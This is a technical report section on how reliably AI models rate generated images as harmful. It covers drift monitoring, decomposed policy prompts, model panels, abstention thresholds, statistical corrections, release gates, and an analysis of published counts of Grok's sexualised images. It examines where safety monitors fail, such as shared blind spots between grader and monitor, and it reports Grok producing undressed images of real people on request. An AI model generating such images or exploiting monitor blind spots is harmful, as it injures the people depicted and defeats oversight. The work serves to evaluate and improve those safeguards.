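### How to monitor a rater

A developer can detect most of these changes with a fixed set of images and a routine for rating it again:

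1. **Build the set.** Include clear violations, harmless images and borderline cases for each category of harm, with labels from several people. Keep it private, because a model may have seen published items in training. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 already-decided papers that it said it recognised, when Guo would have expected about five.
2. **Pin the version.** Use a dated version of the model, and save the policy, prompt, settings and threshold. A company can still change the software around a dated version, so Kamath and colleagues recommend open models, which a tester can download and keep.
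3. **Measure the noise.** Rate the whole set several times on one day and count how many labels flip.
4. **Rate the set again at every change.** *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends regular checks as well, because providers may update a model without notice.
5. **Test the flips.** Compare the old and new label for each image, not just the totals.
6. **Add fresh images.** Have people label a sample from each new generator, and check whether the rater agrees with them as well as it did on the fixed set.

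The fifth step can use McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare generators. Suppose an update changes 24 labels in a set of 500, with 18 images going from harmless to harmful and six going the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably stricter. A 12 to 12 split would give no evidence of a shift in strictness, although the same number of labels had changed. The developer should therefore also compare the 24 changes with the number that occur between identical runs. If that number is usually about five, the update has changed the ratings even if the total number of harmful labels is the same. Comparing the changed labels with the human labels then shows whether the update corrected mistakes or introduced them.

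Each category needs enough images for the test to detect a change. If recall on 100 harmful images falls from 90% to 85% because five labels change, all in the same direction, the drop is still not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06). *DriftGuard* (2026), which deals with toxic text, gives another reason to examine harmful items separately. A model may miss more of the harm even when the data as a whole seem to change little.

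A small set can also understate a change. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two models' ratings fell on opposite sides of the threshold for 12.5% of the 48 fixed items but 33% of a larger pool. Adjusting the scores using the fixed items reduced the 33% to 19%.

Testing more often also creates more chances for a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test after every new observation, using a 5% threshold each time. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

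Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the rater has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. Each time the rater scores an item from the fixed set again, the monitor multiplies the stake by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)$$

Here g_i is the difference between the rater's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q_0 is its average at the start. The size of the bet, λ_i, depends only on earlier results. The stake on this bet grows if scores fall, and the stake on a second bet, with the sign reversed, grows if they rise. If the rater hasn't changed, neither stake grows on average. For a single score, raising an alarm when either stake reaches 40 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however often the developer checks.

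In Li's tests on text, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. Because the items and their human labels never change, the alarm can be set off by a new rater model or prompt, but not by a change in the product's quality. For the same reason, it won't go off when a new generator produces images that the rater misjudges, so the developer still needs people to label new images.

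## Which ways of asking give more reliable ratings?

A developer can sometimes improve ratings without changing the model by asking narrower questions, asking more than once, or having people rate some of the images. The gains in accuracy range from zero to more than 20 percentage points.

### Breaking a policy into small questions

Wang and colleagues developed CLUE, a method that replaces one broad question about an image with many narrow ones. It needs no human labels or extra training. For example, CLUE might have to rate a generated picture of a badly wounded dog.

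1. **Rewrite the rules.** A language model scores each rule for objectivity from 1 to 10 and revises any that score below 9. The original rule on wounds scored 7, partly because it covered injuries that "appear shocking". The new version asks only whether visible, bloody injuries are severe enough to indicate imminent death.
2. **Find the relevant rules.** CLIP measures how close the picture is to each of the 14 rules, and CLUE drops those that fall below a threshold. The dog picture would probably keep the rules on injuries and lose the one on kissing.
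3. **Split each rule into preconditions.** The wound rule becomes three: a person or animal is visible, its body has visible, bloody injuries, and the injuries indicate imminent death. The picture breaks the rule only if all three hold. GPT-4o misjudged some pictures against a full rule but judged the separate preconditions correctly.
4. **Correct for the model's prior leaning.** CLUE asks about each precondition twice, with and without the picture, and compares the probabilities of "Yes".
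5. **Reason at length if the answer is still unclear.** The model writes out its reasoning and then condenses it into a verdict.

The fourth step addresses the problem that many pictures of fatal injuries score below 0.5. Let s be the model's score for "Yes" with the picture and b its score without one. CLUE's default settings give a quick answer in two cases:

$$\text{No if } s < 0.7b, \qquad \text{Yes if } s > 0.8 + 0.2b$$

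If b is 0.2 for the question about imminent death, the cutoffs are 0.14 for "No" and 0.84 for "Yes". If the dog picture scores 0.4, a fixed cutoff of 0.5 would give a "No", but CLUE leaves the question undecided because the score falls between its two cutoffs. The correction mainly prevents hasty "No" answers. A quick "Yes" remains difficult because its cutoff is never below 0.8.

CLUE then uses an object detector to find the main object, removes it from the picture and asks again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, the answer is "Yes". This check helps with errors caused by the background, such as when one model concluded that an animal's throat had been slit because there was blood on the ground and on its legs. The dog picture's score is 0.4, which can't fall by 0.6, so the picture goes on to the last step.

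### What each step gained

Wang and colleagues compared CLUE with a single question containing all the rules. They used the same generated images on which they had tested the older classifiers.

| Model | One question, direct answer | One question, with reasoning | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.0% | 62.2% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.9% | 65.0% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 66.6% | 62.5% | 86.2% |
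| InternVL2-76B | 85.5% | 82.2% | 94.8% |

Telling the models to think step by step lowered accuracy for all four. CLUE raised accuracy by 9 to 22 points compared with asking for a direct answer.

The corrected probabilities contributed most to accuracy, which for InternVL2-8B fell from 87.4% to 66.6% without them and to 82.7% without the preconditions. Removing the main object barely changed recall (91.2% with this step, 90.5% without), but it reduced the need for long reasoning. The relevance check discarded 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those that the images broke. The researchers measured the effect of rewriting for only one rule, the one about swimwear.

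CLUE helped most with unusual rules. InternVL2-76B's accuracy on a rule against kissing with teeth exposed rose from 54% to 97%. But CLUE did worse than a single direct question on two rules about familiar kinds of gore. On the wound rule, it got 77 of 80 images right, while the direct question got all 80. On the rule about decaying bodies, accuracy fell from 95% to 88%. A developer whose policy covers only familiar kinds of gore might therefore gain nothing from CLUE.

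These models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle a longer policy at once. Narrower questions still seem to help, though, as Zhu and colleagues found with GPT-5.4.

CLUE is also slow, taking 22 seconds per image with InternVL2-8B on one graphics processor and 102 seconds with the 76B model on four. At the slower speed, rating the 3,112 images in OpenAI's April test would take 88 hours on one four-processor machine. That is acceptable for testing before a release but too slow for live monitoring. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE's verdicts to train a smaller, faster model.

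### What a checkable rule leaves out

The researchers generated the test images to break or nearly break the rewritten rules, so the high scores show that CLUE can apply those rules but not that the rules capture harm.

Some of the rewritten rules clearly miss part of what the original rules meant. A rule against a person lying on a bed next to someone became a rule against two people on a bed touching each other. The new rule forbids a picture of a parent comforting a sick child in bed, and allows a sexual scene on a sofa. Another rule covered bending over "in a way that accentuates the buttocks". The new version forbids bending at the waist with the buttocks level with the torso or higher, which would include several yoga poses.

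None of the 14 rules makes an exception for news, medicine or art, and none deals with hate or stereotypes. Wang and colleagues argue that developers can break subjective ideas into objective parts, but they haven't shown this for the categories that raters find hardest.

One possible compromise is to ask factual questions about exemptions as well as signs of harm, as Song and colleagues did in the labels for their test. A policy can then allow nudity only in a medical or educational setting. It is harder to judge whether a setting is medical than to judge the angle between two legs, but the rule at least takes the setting into account.

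A developer can test a rewritten rule by having people rate some images under the original rule and comparing their verdicts with the model's under the rewritten one. The images on which the verdicts differ will show whether the rewritten rule is too narrow or too broad.

### Different wordings of one question

Vision-language models can answer the same question differently when it is reworded. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAS, a test of bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. The researchers asked five small models whether people in 5,010 face photographs had each of 100 traits, such as "brave" or "snobbish". They worded every question five ways, including "Is the person in the image brave?" and "Can this person be described as brave?" The probability of "Yes" differed significantly between wordings, and the researchers conclude that a test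 with only one wording can mislead.

GRAS counts a trait as biased if any of the five wordings shows a statistically significant difference between groups, which makes false positives more likely. With five tests at the 5% level, an unbiased model could fail on up to 23 traits in 100. The models failed on 98 to 100, so chance doesn't explain the result, but with thousands of photographs even tiny differences become significant. For harm ratings, averaging the scores across wordings and publishing the range would be better.

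Harm ratings may also depend less on wording than these answers did, because a photograph can show a wound but not whether someone is brave. A developer could test this by asking a policy question in five ways about a few hundred labelled images.

Giving a judge extra information may help more than wording the question better. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), two AI judges graded the safety of chatbots' replies. Their agreement with people (kappa) rose from 0.20–0.30 to 0.45–0.55 when they were given a reference answer, still well below the agreement between people. The closest equivalent for an image rater is a description of the intended harm, which Zhu and colleagues gave their three judges.

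### Training a rater to follow changing policies

Fine-tuning a model on labelled answers can make it follow one policy and ignore any other. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* shows this with SafeEditBench, a set of about 60 harmful images and edited copies with, for example, a weapon replaced by a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, ranging from one that none of the images breaks to one that forbids even a kiss. After fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, one model rated every image safe under all five.

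The researchers trained SafeGuard-VL in two stages to avoid this. In the first stage, it learned to describe harmful images without judging them. The original model left explicit details out of its captions, so a more permissive model added them, and SafeGuard-VL trained on about 100,000 of the improved captions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for reaching the right verdict under whichever policy was in the prompt.

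On UnsafeBench, which has a single policy, F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.67 after the first training stage and 0.72 after the second. Training helped much less on SafeEditBench. The untrained model scored 48.7 out of 100, while a version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 45.6, or 49.4 with edited pairs added to its training data. On this evidence, the training made the model better at recognising harm but hardly any better at following an unfamiliar policy.

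Song and colleagues trained their model, PolicyShiftGuard, directly for that skill. They showed it the same image under a policy that blocks the image and a policy that allows it. The training penalises the model unless its score for "unsafe" is higher under the blocking policy by a set margin. Their main measure counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right.

| Rater | Accuracy | Both verdicts right |
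|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 2% |
| SafeGuard-VL | 53% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 51% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 72% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time, so Llama Guard 4's 2% suggests that it nearly always gives an image the same verdict, whatever the policy. Without the penalty for pairs, PolicyShiftGuard's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.59. On policies that were new to it, PolicyShiftGuard got both verdicts right for 70% of pairs, compared with 56% for Gemini, although Gemini had higher overall accuracy on those policies.

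Training PolicyShiftGuard to reason before answering lowered its F1 to 0.65. Reasoning raised the accuracy of one untrained model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 60% to 67%, but increased the time per answer from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. Given these mixed results, it makes sense to save long reasoning for uncertain images, as CLUE does.

### Repeated runs and panels of models

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps only when the model is usually right about the image. If a model misjudges an image on 20% of runs, the majority of nine runs is wrong about 2% of the time. If it misjudges the image on 60% of runs, the majority is wrong 73% of the time, so voting makes the result worse.

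A panel of different models can correct some of the mistakes that one model makes on most or all runs, but only if the models fail on different images. A common formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

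A panel of nine models voting together was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes barely helped. A panel still has some use when a developer has no human labels to identify the best model.

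Leading models seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of chatbot replies from a safety dataset. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Individually, they were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.1 independent votes, and its majority was right 71% of the time. More independence doesn't always mean more accuracy, though. On a general dataset, the three leading models were right 93% of the time and the mixed panel 92%.

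Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found that 17 vision-language models were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes on questions about images. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right. Bugaud raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 points by having the models vote within their families first and then combining the families' votes. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found low error correlations between models with different architectures, which is more encouraging for mixed panels.

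These studies didn't measure harm ratings of images, so a developer should estimate the correlation on labelled images from each harm category. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports the closest result, in which the majority vote of three vision-language models matched human labels 95% of the time. Those models judged whether another model's reasoning was unsafe, and the figure doesn't show whether the best of the three would have done equally well alone.

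Split votes can be useful too. For its text labels, *SafeAtlas-VL* turned the votes of three judges into five levels of risk instead of recording only the majority. It kept only the images on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o agreed. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes hard images, and two models from one company may well make the same mistake.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

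Rastogi and colleagues tried to get different viewpoints from a single model, a small Gemma with 4 billion parameters. They gave it the images that people had rated for DIVE, told it to take the perspective of each of the 30 demographic groups in turn, and compared its scores with that group's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

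The average correlation was 0.02 without a description of the group and 0.23 with one. Adding a few example ratings made no further difference.

The description may not have caused the improvement, because the prompt that included it also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. The shorter prompt, without the description, didn't explain the numbers, so a model could easily misinterpret the scale and produce scores unrelated to people's. Rastogi and colleagues could separate the two effects by adding the explanation of the scale to the shorter prompt.

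A correlation of 0.23 is also weak, and it was about the same for every group. We could conclude that the model had learned a group's viewpoint only if its scores for Black women, for example, matched Black women's ratings better than they matched other people's. Otherwise, it may only have become slightly better at predicting people's ratings in general. Rastogi and colleagues call the improvement small and inconsistent, and point out that their model was much smaller than the leading ones. For now, a developer who wants to know what a group finds harmful has to ask its members.

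### Sending uncertain images to people

A rater can abstain when its confidence is low and leave the image to a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) start with a cheap judge and pass each uncertain item to a stronger one, which can also abstain. They prove that this method can guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method reached that level while judging almost 80% of the items.

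The cutoff for abstaining should be chosen using labelled examples. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) explains the procedure for models that check claims about images. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A tester calculates both at several cutoffs and, among the cutoffs with acceptably low risk, picks the one with the most coverage. Risk can look low by luck in a small sample, so the tester judges each cutoff by an upper confidence limit on its risk.

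Suppose a developer has 300 labelled images, wants a risk of at most 5%, and considers two cutoffs for the model's confidence:

| Confidence needed | Images answered | Wrong | Measured risk | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 250 | 8 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 4.3% |

Only the 0.9 cutoff is strict enough, so people would have to rate about a third of the images. Each limit in the table uses 97.5% confidence, which gives 95% confidence for the two together. A developer who tries more cutoffs needs a higher confidence level for each. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the labelled ones, so using a new generator requires new labels.

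Overall risk is a poor target when harm is rare, because a model that confidently passes every image would meet it without sending any for review. The developer should therefore set a separate cutoff for "safe" verdicts to limit the share of harmful images that pass without review. Setting this cutoff takes many harmful examples, because even if only two out of 100 pass, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

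Besides the model's probability, inconsistent decisions may signal doubt. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares a moderation system's decisions on two versions of the same text, one in plain English and one that mixes languages. If the decisions differ, the text goes to a person. An image rater could likewise refer an image to a person when two wordings of a question, or two crops of the image, produce different verdicts.

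All these methods miss mistakes that a model makes confidently and consistently. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes images on which three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, without really using the picture. A panel of those models would have been unanimous, and no reasonable confidence cutoff would have sent the images to a person. Comparing answers with and without the picture, as CLUE does, might expose some of these cases. To find the rest, people also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

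## How do rating errors distort a measured rate of harmful images?

Even a well-designed rater makes some mistakes, and those mistakes change the share of images it flags. That share is made up of correct flags and false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard equation:

$$p = R\,\theta + (1 - S)(1 - \theta)$$

Here θ is the true share of harmful images, p is the share the rater flags on average, R is the rater's recall, and S is the rater's specificity.

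Suppose 1% of a generator's images are harmful, and the rater has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 images, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 1.89%, almost twice the true rate, and about half of the flags are false.

A rater that misses a lot of harm makes the measured rate too low. If its recall is 30% and it raises almost no false alarms, a true rate of 5% would be measured as about 1.5%. OpenAI's moderation service had about that recall on sexual images at a threshold of 0.5.

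Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is (1 − S) / (2 − S − R). For the first rater, that rate is about 9%, so the rater makes generators with a lower true rate look more harmful than they are and generators with a higher one look less harmful.

Errors can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the first rater's measured rate falls by only about a third, from 2.78% to 1.89%.

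False alarms may have hidden part of the improvement in OpenAI's comparison of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0. The published rates of unsafe pictures shown, 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.64% for Images 2.0, are not corrected for grading errors. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless pictures, and the safeguards correctly let those pictures through. Those false alarms would add about 0.8 points to each rate. The true rates would then be roughly 0.3% and 0.9%, a fall of about two-thirds instead of one-third. The 1% is only an assumption, and chance could also explain the published difference, but even a very small share of false alarms matters when measured rates are this low.

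### Equally harmful generators with different scores

Suppose 5% of the images from each of two generators are harmful. The first makes realistic photographs, on which the rater's recall is 80%, and the second makes paintings, on which its recall is 40%. If specificity is 99.5% for both, the measured rates are 4.5% and 2.5%. The second generator looks much safer only because the rater misses more of its harmful images.

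In a study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, people rated 50 images from each generator for prompts that asked for sexual images, and OpenAI's moderation service rated the full set. The last column divides the share of images the service flagged as sexual by the share people did. This gives a rough estimate of the service's recall because nearly all of its sexual flags were correct.

| Generator | Sexual, according to people | Flagged by OpenAI's service | Rough recall |
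|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% | 16% |
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 45.8% | 85% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 32.6% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% | 29% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32% | 10.6% | 33% |

Based on the flags, AbsoluteReality's rate of harmful images is more than four times FLUX.1-dev's, but people rated FLUX.1-dev slightly worse, at 66% against 54%. With only 50 images per model, the difference in people's ratings could be chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a fourfold gap in the other direction.

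Severity may be part of the reason, since the service rarely flags merely suggestive images. But people graded only 23 of the 250 images from these prompts as mild. Even if all 23 came from FLUX.1-dev, another 20% of its images would be moderate or extreme, about twice the share the service flagged.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues reasonably treat the flag rates of high-precision tools as minimum estimates of harm, but minimums can't be used to rank generators. The researchers say the flags confirm that AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, which hobbyists adapted to make explicit images, are more likely to produce such images. The human labels don't support this, because FLUX.1-dev, a standard model, had the highest rate.

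Calculating a minimum rate also requires a reliable estimate of precision. Rekognition's 100% precision on hate is based on only 16 flags, all of them correct. The published confidence interval runs from 100% to 100% because the researchers calculated it by resampling those flags, which can never produce an incorrect one. An exact calculation gives a lower limit of about 79%.

### Correcting for known error rates

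A tester who knows the rater's recall and specificity can solve the first equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + S - 1}{R + S - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. In the first example, it turns 1.89% back into 0.0089 / 0.89, or 1%.

In practice, testers have to estimate recall and specificity from a calibration set, a group of images that both people and the model have labelled. This adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

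$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{S(1-S)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{R(1-R)}{m_1}}{(R+S-1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of images the model rates, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful images in the calibration set. The table applies this to the first example, with 10,000 rated images and a true rate of 1%.

| Images labelled by people | 95% margin of error |
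|---|---|
| 200 harmless, 100 harmful | ±1.6 points |
| 2,000 harmless, 100 harmful | ±0.57 points |
| 2,000 harmless, 1,000 harmful | ±0.57 points |
| 2,100 chosen at random, without using the model | ±0.43 points |

When harm is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so labelling more harmful images barely reduces it. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a pilot set of about ten harmful and ten harmless images, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In this example, the best split is about 33 harmless images for every harmful one.

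In the last row, having people label 2,100 random images without using the model would give a more precise answer than the correction. The correction's main advantage is that a tester may be able to reuse the calibration set for other generators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this works only if the rater's error rates stay the same.

Correcting every generator's flag rate with the same recall can give very inaccurate rates for sexual images. OpenAI's service had a rough recall of 46% across the five generators. Dividing each flag rate by 0.46 gives 23% for FLUX.1-dev, where people found 66%, and 99% for AbsoluteReality, where people found 54%. A shared correction also can't fix a wrong ranking, because it divides every generator's rate by the same number.

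The correction also fails when a rater is close to chance, because it divides by R + S − 1, which is then close to zero. In the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, ShieldGemma 2 had a recall of 20% and a specificity of about 75% on sexual images. Dividing by the resulting value of about −0.05 would magnify any error in the measured rate about 20 times and reverse the order of the generators.

The corrected rate can be negative. If a rater with an estimated specificity of 99% and a recall of 90% flags only 0.8% of images, the formula gives −0.2%. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at zero, but a negative result doesn't prove that the generator is harmless. Harmful images may be too rare for this rater to measure, or the rater may raise fewer false alarms on these images than on the calibration set.

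*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. From 164 labelled pairs, the researchers estimated its recall at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. They then corrected its results on 65,704 pairs and calculated intervals by resampling both the papers and the error rates. The specificity estimate comes from three mistakes in 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. With that much uncertainty, the method would be too imprecise to be useful for a generator whose true rate of harmful images is around 1%.

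### Combining model ratings with a random human sample

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. People label a random sample of the images under test, and the model's ratings of all the images make the estimate more precise. A version called PPI++, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* presents it, is

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

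Here h is the share of the sample that people call harmful, p_sample is the share of the sample that the model flags, and p_rest is the share of the other images that it flags. The weight λ sets how much the model's ratings count.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 images and find 14 harmful ones, or 1.4%. The model flags 2.3% of the same sample but 1.89% of the rest, so the sample probably has a higher share of harmful images than the rest. With λ at 0.43, the estimate falls to 1.4% + 0.43 × (1.89% − 2.3%), or about 1.2%.

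According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the rater is biased. A rater that flags too many images does so in both the sample and the rest, so the subtraction removes the excess.

Precision improves only modestly when harm is rare. In the example, 1,000 human labels alone give a margin of about ±0.62 points. With λ at 0.43, about the best value, the margin is ±0.49, which would take roughly 1,600 human labels alone to match. With λ at 1, the margin is ±0.70, which is worse than ignoring the model, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

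The method depends on the sample being random. If the tester instead uses a calibration set of 2,000 harmless and 100 harmful images, with λ at 1, the estimate averages 1.4% when the true rate is 1%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this bias because it uses recall and specificity separately, and neither depends on how many harmful images the calibration set contains. But an old calibration set doesn't work for a new generator if the rater makes different mistakes on its images, whereas a random sample of those images still does.

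*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods also assume that earlier answers don't affect which items people label next. A developer who has people label only the images the model rates with low confidence therefore can't treat those labels as a random sample.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends a simpler method to start with: using the model's scores to group the images before choosing which ones people label. More complicated corrections should be used only if they prove worth the extra effort. For example, people could label all 189 images that the model flagged and a random 811 of the 9,811 it passed. They would find 90 harmful images in the first group. If they found one in the second, that would suggest about 12 among all the passed images, for an estimated overall rate of 1.02%. The 95% interval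 would run from about 0.9% to 1.6%. If people instead labelled 1,000 random images and found ten harmful ones, it would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### Mistakes that the grader and the monitor share

Labelling some of the passed images also reveals harm that no automated rater detected. OpenAI's combined recall of 96.1% for Images 2.0 (658 of 685) leaves out any harmful image that the grader and the safeguards all miss, and the "safe output" figure of 99.1% counts that image as safe.

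The monitor's reported recall would be about right if the grader and the monitor missed different pictures. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful pictures. The grader finds 800, and the monitor catches 700 of those, so the reported recall is 87.5%. If the monitor also catches 87.5% of the 200 that the grader missed, that figure is correct. If it catches only 40 of them, its true recall is 74%. Related models often make the same mistakes, so the second case is quite possible.

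Having people check a random sample of the pictures that both the grader and the safeguards passed would answer the question. The table assumes that the safeguards would have passed all 2,427 pictures the grader passed, and that the grader was right about all 685 violations.

| Harmful pictures in an audit of 300 | Estimated number missed by both | Combined recall | Harmful pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
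| 0 | 0 | 96.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 24 | 92.8% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 73 | 86.8% | 3.2% |

These estimates are rough. With nine harmful pictures in the audit, the number missed could plausibly be from 33 to 136, which puts recall between 80% and 92%. Even if the audit had found none, up to about 30 harmful pictures could have been missed. But a few people can rate 300 pictures in about a day, and the result could more than triple the published rate of harmful pictures shown.

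The auditors shouldn't know what the models decided, and their sample should include some flagged pictures so that they don't expect every picture to be harmless.

### The 2026 counts of sexualised Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Three groups used AI models to estimate how many of its images were sexualised:

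- The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million in nine days, showed sexualised women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days.
- AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it collected (Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*).

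The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things over different periods. CCDH included men and children and counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised.

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had made. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's finding that 12,995 of them were sexualised. With a sample this large, the margin of error from chance is only ±0.7 percentage points.

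Rating errors could matter far more. The rater, GPT-4.1-mini, had an F1 of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). That score doesn't show whether the model flagged too much or too little. If every mistake was a false alarm, precision was about 90% and the true share was 59%. If every mistake was a miss, recall was about 90% and the true share was 72%. CCDH estimated 3 million, but the true number could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million, even if the F1 is exactly right for these images.

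An F1 of 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a rater that flags every image would score 79% if 65% of the images in the test were sexualised. *RISE* measured an F1 of only 78% for the same model on other generated images, though it used a stricter definition and fewer of its images were explicit.

A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*) that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample", which could suggest that people checked all 20,000 images. Red Hot Cyber describes manual checks only for the images of children. CCDH found 101 of these in the sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. The true number may be higher, because the model may have missed some. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

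Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women among 525,000 Grok images and another to decide whether those images were sexual. Reporters then reviewed a selection to confirm that the models were right. The article doesn't give an error rate or say whether the selection included images that the models had not flagged. It links to Grounding DINO, an object detector, and OpenAI's moderation service, which were probably the two models. If so, the article is right to report its estimate as "at least" 41%, because the moderation service tends to miss sexual images rather than wrongly flag other images as sexual. The service's recall was 30% in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, but that figure can't be used to correct the estimate. Dividing 41% by 0.30 gives 137%, so recall must have been higher on Grok's images.

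Bouchaud used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and reports that checking 100 images by hand confirmed the model's percentages. A share measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so this check could have missed a substantial bias. Bouchaud also looked at every image that the model had identified as showing a person who appeared to be 18 or younger, about 2% of the 20,000, and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. As in CCDH's count, nobody checked for images in which the model had overestimated someone's age.

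None of these problems changes the main finding that Grok made sexualised images on an enormous scale. Because sexualised images were so common, having people label a small random sample would have made the estimates much more precise. If people had labelled 500 of CCDH's images and the model had made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, prediction-powered inference would have given a margin of error of about ±2.2 percentage points, compared with ±4.2 from the human labels alone.

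## How reliable must a rating be before it can decide a release?

A release gate usually has much less room for error than the estimates of Grok's sexualised images, where the rates were around 50%. If the limit is 1% and the measured rate is 0.5%, a rater that misses slightly more than half of the harmful images can pass a model that should fail. The reliability a gate needs therefore depends on the limit, how far the measured rate is below it, and how serious a wrong decision would be.

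### Choosing a limit and a level of confidence

Judging a limit such as 1% of hostile prompts requires an estimate of how many harmful pictures it would allow. If one in 1,000 of the 4 billion images that people create each week with OpenAI's products came from a hostile request, a 1% limit would allow about 40,000 harmful pictures a week. The one in 1,000 is invented, because OpenAI says only that its test prompts don't represent how often people make such requests. A developer also needs different limits for different harms, because 40,000 suggestive poses might be tolerable but 40,000 usable weapon diagrams would not be.

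A gate can wrongly pass a harmful generator or wrongly block a safe one. Let P be the probability, given the test results, that the true rate is above the limit. Releasing the generator then has an expected cost of P × C_pass, where C_pass is the cost of wrongly passing it. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_block. Releasing is the better choice only if

$$P < \frac{C_{block}}{C_{block} + C_{pass}}$$

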